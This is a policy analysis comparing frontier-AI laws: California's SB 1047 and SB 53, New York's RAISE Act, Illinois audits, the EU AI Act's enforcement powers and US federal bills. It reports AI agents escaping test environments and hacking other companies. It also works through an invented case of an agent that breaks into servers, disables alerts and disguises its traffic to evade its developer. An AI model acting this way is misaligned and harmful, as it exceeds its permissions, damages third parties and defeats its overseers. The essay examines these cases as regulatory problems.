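Earlier versions of SB 1047 gave the state a larger role. The March 2024 bill would have created a state entity to oversee the development of these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Developers would have certified their compliance to this Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. In August, legislators removed the division and the threat of perjury charges. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take reasonable care, and limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic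 had asked for several of these changes. The final bill instead included a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's rules on audits and compute thresholds but not individual models.

Most of the industry remained opposed to the bill. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* describes fierce opposition from start-ups, technology giants and several Democratic members of the House of Representatives. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. Anthropic, however, told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

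In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Earlier that month, he had warned of a "chilling effect on the industry".

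The objection about smaller models is right that compute thresholds have a real weakness, but this is a reason to cover more models rather than none. The objection about settings is less convincing. As thezvi argued at the time, if a company has already built a dangerous general-purpose model, rules about its uses are hard to enforce on users and even harder to enforce on the model. The Hugging Face incident later illustrated this, because the agents were still being tested and nobody had deployed them in any setting.

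### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group, co-led by Li, that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Its general approach was "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and others check it.

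The final report came out in June 2025. A month later Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. The rewritten bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote, so the bill relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they did. It passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

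The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the law as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | No separate duty for a new training run |
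| Dangerous models | No release or internal use at unreasonable risk | No ban, but the company must follow its own published safety framework |
| Internal use | Assessment before use begins | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None required, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
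| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| New public body | Board that approves rules | None for supervising developers |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders against a developer | Yes | Only to protect whistleblowers |

California's legislature passed both bills, but they address different stages of development. SB 1047 would have applied before training. SB 53 requires a company to disclose its assessments of a model when it releases the model, and to send the state periodic summaries about internal use. The company may propose a different reasonable schedule for those summaries.

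The most useful part of SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its model weights, manages internal use and responds to incidents. A developer that does not follow its framework can be liable for a penalty. But each developer decides how demanding its promises are, and it can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

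SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. If the computing power for a model cost $500 million, the penalty could have been up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm and $150 million for each later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to.

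SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year and the legislature decides. This prevents officials from quietly widening the law's scope, but a busy legislature could easily let the threshold go out of date.

### An incident during internal testing

An invented case shows how the reporting rules work. A large developer is testing an unreleased agent. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into a logistics company's servers and deletes records, costing the company $3 million. No one is injured. The developer's security team discovers all this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

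Its lawyers first have to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
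- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The damage is 0.3% of the $1 billion threshold and no one is injured. Unless the agent deceived its developer, the company probably has nothing to report. A similar case occurred in 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

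The fourth definition would apply if the agent also disabled an alert and disguised its traffic so that staff would not notice, the test was not designed to provoke this behaviour, and the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and states whether the incident involved internal use.

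If lives are at imminent risk, for example because the logistics company delivers blood to hospitals, the developer has until 9 a.m. on 2 March to tell the police or another suitable authority. This deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so the Act, read literally, might not require a report about a dangerous agent that had not deceived anyone until somebody was hurt.

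SB 1047's broader definition included any autonomous behaviour that a user had not requested and that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The developer would have had to report to the Attorney General by 9 a.m. on 4 March. It could still have argued that an attack on a logistics company did not raise that risk, but its case would have been much weaker than under SB 53.

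The Office of Emergency Services must review each report it receives and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not let the office inspect the test environment, demand the logs or halt the testing. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

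If the developer reports late or not at all, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. He can also sue if the developer's framework promised a secure test environment that the developer did not provide. This second claim would probably be his best under SB 53 in the version without deception.

Outsiders and staff can challenge a developer's decision not to report. The logistics company could notify the Office of Emergency Services, though the office need not review reports from the public. Employees whose job is to manage these risks can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to think it broke the law. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

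SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement the law, describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Better information would help with both. According to the study, California still has to decide what the law covers, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The study also calls for the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. As the invented case shows, an AI agent could break into another company without the state hearing about it, which would be a serious gap in a law meant to produce evidence.

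Another difficulty is that few people have the relevant expertise. One researcher who co-wrote the study now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the agency understand technical reports. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the governor's expert group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, has joined OpenAI. The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI show how hard it will be for the state to compete for staff, though they do not discredit the study, which asks for stronger reporting.

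### New York narrows its bill, and audits return

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York was the first to follow it. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

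Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The amended law does not ban risky releases, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. New York did keep a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gave the work to a new office within its financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois then went further than either state. Representative Daniel Didech's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, while California officials can learn this only from the company, a whistleblower or an investigation.

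Two California bills of September 2026 also deal with outside checks. In its 2025 form, SB 813 provided for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state would recognise to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405, as introduced, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct. The bills address a problem that Illinois will soon face, since a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. An early version of SB 813 also offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also give careless companies a reason to choose a lenient certifier.

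Newsom has returned to an idea from SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, which would have required a shutdown capability before training. In September he signed an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, as well as two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Agents that can interfere with monitoring may make such a capability harder to build than the bill's drafters expected.

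OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, asked California in August to extend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. These changes would close much of the gap in the invented case. OpenAI did not ask for the state to have the power to halt testing.

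On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Didech asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development, because they thought progress would probably be faster than government action. They added that the pact should not replace laws.

### Alleged breaches and the first state lawsuit

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The dispute concerns the framework OpenAI published in May, which provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas says OpenAI did not publish these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Romanian outlet Capital, relaying a Fortune report in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), adds that OpenAI denies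 any breach.

OpenAI says it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and that the May document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. Midas replies that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. The complaint is serious because OpenAI repeatedly lost control of agents over the summer. But Midas cannot sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under that law. Even if the Attorney General won on all three models and the court counted one violation for each, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

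Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but apparently not under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists one claim for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety, and one for public nuisance. The suit followed an investigative subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first.

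The suit could reach further into development than SB 53 does. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He also wants the company to give up any profits from unlawful conduct. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, they would owe $400,000. The figure could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. An order to change how OpenAI works would probably still matter more than the money.

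Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that the case might also produce a fuller account of events, because each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement could prevent that. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times. It also told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

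Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge who granted it would be issuing a stop order under general law.

Both attorneys general are using old laws for a new purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. Their procedure is fairer because OpenAI can read the accusations, answer them in court and appeal. But a judge would have to decide what safe testing means without the technical standards or staff that a specialised regulator could have, and the ruling would bind only OpenAI.

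### Federal preemption and industry money

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from a budget bill. In September the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether it could use its authority against state AI laws. Twenty-four attorneys general opposed the idea, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

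An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and by late 2026 SB 53 was still in force. Several bills in Congress could override it. Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow that standard instead. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

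Encode is one of three groups that the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names as sponsors of the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, accuses OpenAI of asking Newsom for a wider exception that would exempt companies working with the federal government on evaluations. He also says that OpenAI subpoenaed his messages with legislators about SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that the subpoena was part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. The Midas Project received a similar subpoena. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, demanding messages about a bill could discourage small groups from supporting future bills.

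Election spending grew as well. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund favors one national framework over separate state laws, and it made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections, including one in California. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. The veto of SB 1047 came a year before the first of these funds existed, so this money can't explain it. But Hochul was negotiating the RAISE Act while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores, the act's author.

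### Opposition or better arguments

In both California and New York, the legislature passed the broader bill and the governor insisted on a narrower one. Legislators had heard the industry's objections and, at least after amending the bills, mostly rejected them. Governors are easier to lobby because each state has only one, but they also have to think about the whole state's economy, which can put pressure on them even without lobbying. California had strong reasons to keep its developers happy. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

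Newsom's stated reasons only partly explain the outcome. He vetoed SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, then signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and limits most of its duties to large companies. He could reasonably reply that a crude threshold is good enough to decide who must file reports but not who may release a product. The expert report supports that distinction, since it treats training compute as a first filter. But Newsom had picked a prominent opponent of the first bill to help lead the experts, so their advice is not fully independent evidence.

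The expansion since the summer of 2026 suggests that facts influence these laws. OpenAI asked for wider rules only after its agents had attacked another company, and Newsom issued his order on kill switches after the same events. Opposition probably determined how much could become law in 2024 and 2025, while the expert report helped determine which duties survived. It is hard to be more precise without the governors' private correspondence.

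California's loss is easier to estimate. SB 1047 would not have banned the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because its ban on risky use exempted reasonable evaluation. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have added little in that case, since OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, soon after discovering it. The deadline might have mattered more for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team had documented by 12 August. If that breach met SB 1047's definition, Bonta would have known by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Australia.

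## The EU AI Office: powers tied to market access

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to take a model off the EU market, which neither AISI nor the state agencies in California, New York and Illinois can do. It gained this power on 2 August 2026 under the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work. Because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, a developer deals with one office instead of 27 national regulators.

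The Commission's power applies only within the EU, so it can't halt a training run in Texas or prevent a company from selling the same model in Canada. How much this matters depends on how much a developer would lose by leaving the EU market, and on how much harm its models could cause Europeans from outside it.

### Classification and notice

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Such a risk, as defined in the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, comes from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely. Under *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours. The Commission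 can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change theirs.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Because developers budget compute in advance, a company that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations may have to give notice before training starts. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate releases, especially of open models, because compliance is harder to secure after release, according to a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

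The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before it trains or releases the model. It can argue that the model is harmless despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A company can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

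### What developers owe before release

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to reduce risks expressly covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page shows.

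The Commission can ask how a company handled risks while training a model that reaches the EU market, and can fine the company if it handled them badly. If the company never puts the model on that market, the Commission may have no provider to enforce these duties against.

The Act describes the duties in a few lines. Independent experts worked out the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it obeys the law, and companies that don't sign must show this by other means.

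The code's safety chapter comes closer than the Act itself to governing development. Its main rule, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue its development, release or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, describing how they have used it, including to build other models, and how they intend to develop it over the next six months. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code does not require it to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

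The code also sets deadlines in days for reports due "without undue delay". A signatory that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send a first report, or two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the Medicare breach had hit a European agency and been serious enough to qualify, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office within five days of its security team documenting it, by 17 August at the latest. That assumes the Act applies to an agent that its developer is still testing, which lawyers dispute.

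### Research, testing and internal use

Article 2(6) exempts models built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market or goes into service.

Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly. A general-purpose model that both helps with research and writes a company's contracts has more than one purpose, so it doesn't qualify. A model built only to automate AI research is a harder case. Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the model is put into service. On that reading, a company that uses a model to develop its next commercial product can't claim the scientific exemption for that work.

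It is less certain whether the Act covers internal deployment. Article 2 applies the Act to AI systems that a company "puts into service", which includes its own use, but to general-purpose models only once they are on the market. A developer could argue that a model used only by its own staff is not on the market. Pistillo answers that staff rarely use a model on its own. They use a system built around it, with tools and permissions, and a recital treats a model inside such a system as being on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the same view, but allows an exception for purely internal processes unless the model has systemic risk.

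This is a reasonable interpretation, but it depends heavily on a recital, and recitals can't override the articles. It also has a geographical limit, because "putting into service" means first use in the Union. The AI Office would have a much stronger case if engineers in a Dublin office used an unreleased model than if only their colleagues in San Francisco did. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, which may or may not have included use in the Union.

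The summer's incidents made the Act's exclusion of testing a more urgent issue. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, complained that it does not cover research, testing or development and leaves Europeans unprotected (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

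Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest this view, and they have good arguments from the text. The exclusion in Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case with a model already on sale in Europe, since the exclusion covers only work before release. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 as well as Mythos, so whether the Act covered a given test could depend on when the model involved went on sale in the EU.

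### A refusal, step by step

Suppose a company sells a model in Europe and an employee tells the AI Office that the model can disable its own monitoring. The company denies this and refuses to cooperate.

The Commission would begin by requesting information under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The company has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for sending nothing or something misleading, even if it has broken no other rule.

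If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test the model. AISI has no right to any of this. But officials cannot enter the company and take the model, so if the company still refuses access, the Commission can only fine it again.

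*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't expressly limit evaluations to released models, but a developer could argue that the obligations begin only when the model reaches the market. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

The Commission can next use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a company reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request is in effect an order, because a company that ignores it risks a fine. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. I expect many disputes to end this way, since it spares both sides a trial.

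As Article 93 is written, the Commission might find it easier to order an uncooperative company to withdraw a model than to order better safeguards. It can order safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a company that blocks the evaluation also blocks the evidence needed for the order. The Commission can separately order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would want to know why the Commission had skipped the lesser measure.

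Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page confirms that every Commission decision under the Act is open to review. By contrast, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without giving the company a hearing or stating its reasons.

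This fairness makes the process slow. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the last appeal ended in 2024. But a challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision. Unless the court suspended a withdrawal order, the company would have to obey it during the case or risk a further fine.

The Commission has stronger tools for AI systems than for models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises and impose penalties that increase until the company complies. It has few duties to enforce with these powers for now. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*, most AI agents count as AI systems, but most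 of the duties apply only to "high-risk" uses such as education or the courts, and lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or later.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | AI systems built on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| What may the Commission do? | Demand information and access, order safeguards or withdrawal, fine | Demand information, inspect premises, withdraw the system, fine |
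| How early does it reach? | Notice from the planning of training; sanctions once the model is on the EU market, and arguably once staff in the EU use it | From release or first use in the EU |
| What does its authority rest on? | Statute, with court review | Statute, with court review |
| What happens on refusal? | A fine, and possibly loss of the EU market | A fine, mounting penalties, and possibly loss of the EU market |

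### The fine and the market

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for model developers at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With turnover T, the ceiling is:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum fine can be proportionately larger for a small developer. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

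Because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, it lags behind the turnover of companies that grow quickly. If a company's turnover rises from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, the maximum is €300 million, or 0.75% of current turnover. That is still hundreds of times California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer much more than a fine. If the company with €20 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, it takes in about €11 million a day there, and a 55-day withdrawal would cost it as much as the largest possible fine. A developer with few European customers, or one whose most valuable use of a model is internal, would lose far less, so the Commission would have little power over it.

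### Meta, xAI and Washington

The code of practice drew the first open resistance from developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Its chief of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach.

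Both companies are still bound by the law. Meta has the duties in Article 55 if it sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, but the AI Office has to judge Meta's methods without the code as a shared standard. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, but Article 55 requires only evaluation, and the expectation of outside testers comes mainly from the code. Meta could therefore contest a duty that OpenAI has accepted. Companies have a mild reason to sign, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. xAI's choice matters less for safety, since it accepted the relevant chapter.

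The American government has opposed the rules on the companies' behalf. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft code. The Commission published the code anyway, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Washington has been harsher about the EU's separate rules for online platforms. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million under those rules, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind them, from entering the United States. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so its leaders have to weigh any large AI fine against other European interests. Benifei has asked for the AI Office to have political backing and operational independence, which suggests he doubts it has enough of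 either.

Developers can also keep their models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images from companies and individuals based there, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, so the case is weak evidence about the AI Act, but it shows that a large company will forgo part of the European market. The US government's restriction on foreign access was the obstacle with Anthropic's Mythos. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation before it could test the model, and that an EU official admitted the same could happen again.

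A safety regulator might welcome a dangerous model's absence from the European market. Virkkunen has similarly said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). But the model's agents can still reach European servers even if the model is not offered in Europe.

### Thirty-seven officials and their first questions

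A3, the unit that supervises the most advanced models, had 37 officials when its powers took effect, according to a Politico report relayed by the Croatian outlet tportal. The whole AI Office has about 125 staff. AISI, which has no power to compel anyone, has more than 100 people in technical roles alone. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its present head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but none in AI safety. His safety lead, Simon Möller, came from Google. Private companies pay far more than the Commission, and at least one specialist who had tested models for OpenAI has already left. The *Digital Omnibus* tells the Commission to give the Office enough permanent expert staff, but only in a recital and subject to the budget.

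The Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

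The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking it may ignore them. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about AI systems, though it can be fined for giving a false answer. For models, Article 91 does not treat simple requests separately, and the company must reply.

In October the inquiry shifted to the escaped agents. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on the 9th and later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies under scrutiny. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on the 14th, and other outlets soon wrote about an investigation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*, the Office had found the two companies' voluntary explanations insufficient.

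The companies answered the first requests, and on 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She described formal investigations as a possible next step, so the October headlines were probably premature. She announced no compelled evaluation, withdrawal or fine.

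## Three bills before the US Congress

Congress, unlike the European Commission, can make rules for a training run in Texas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that members had put forward by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and a Republican colleague introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

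Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. The regulator would have statutory authority, which CAISI's testing agreements and the White House Accord cannot provide. The table marks points from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
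| Who tests? | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Do federal safety standards bind? | No | In effect, as conditions of a licence | Yes |
| Does release need approval? | No, but the government can block a model | Yes | Models must meet the standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Are training and internal use covered? | Yes, by company frameworks and stop orders (July) | The licence applies at release | Yes, by tests before internal use and possible limits on development |
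| Who can issue a stop order? | The Commerce Secretary (July) | The government can block a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary |
| What happens on refusal? | Fines of up to $10 million a day for defying a stop order (July) | No licence, so no lawful release | A blocked release |
| What happens to stronger state laws? | They survive | They survive | They survive |

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, such as breaking into another company's servers.

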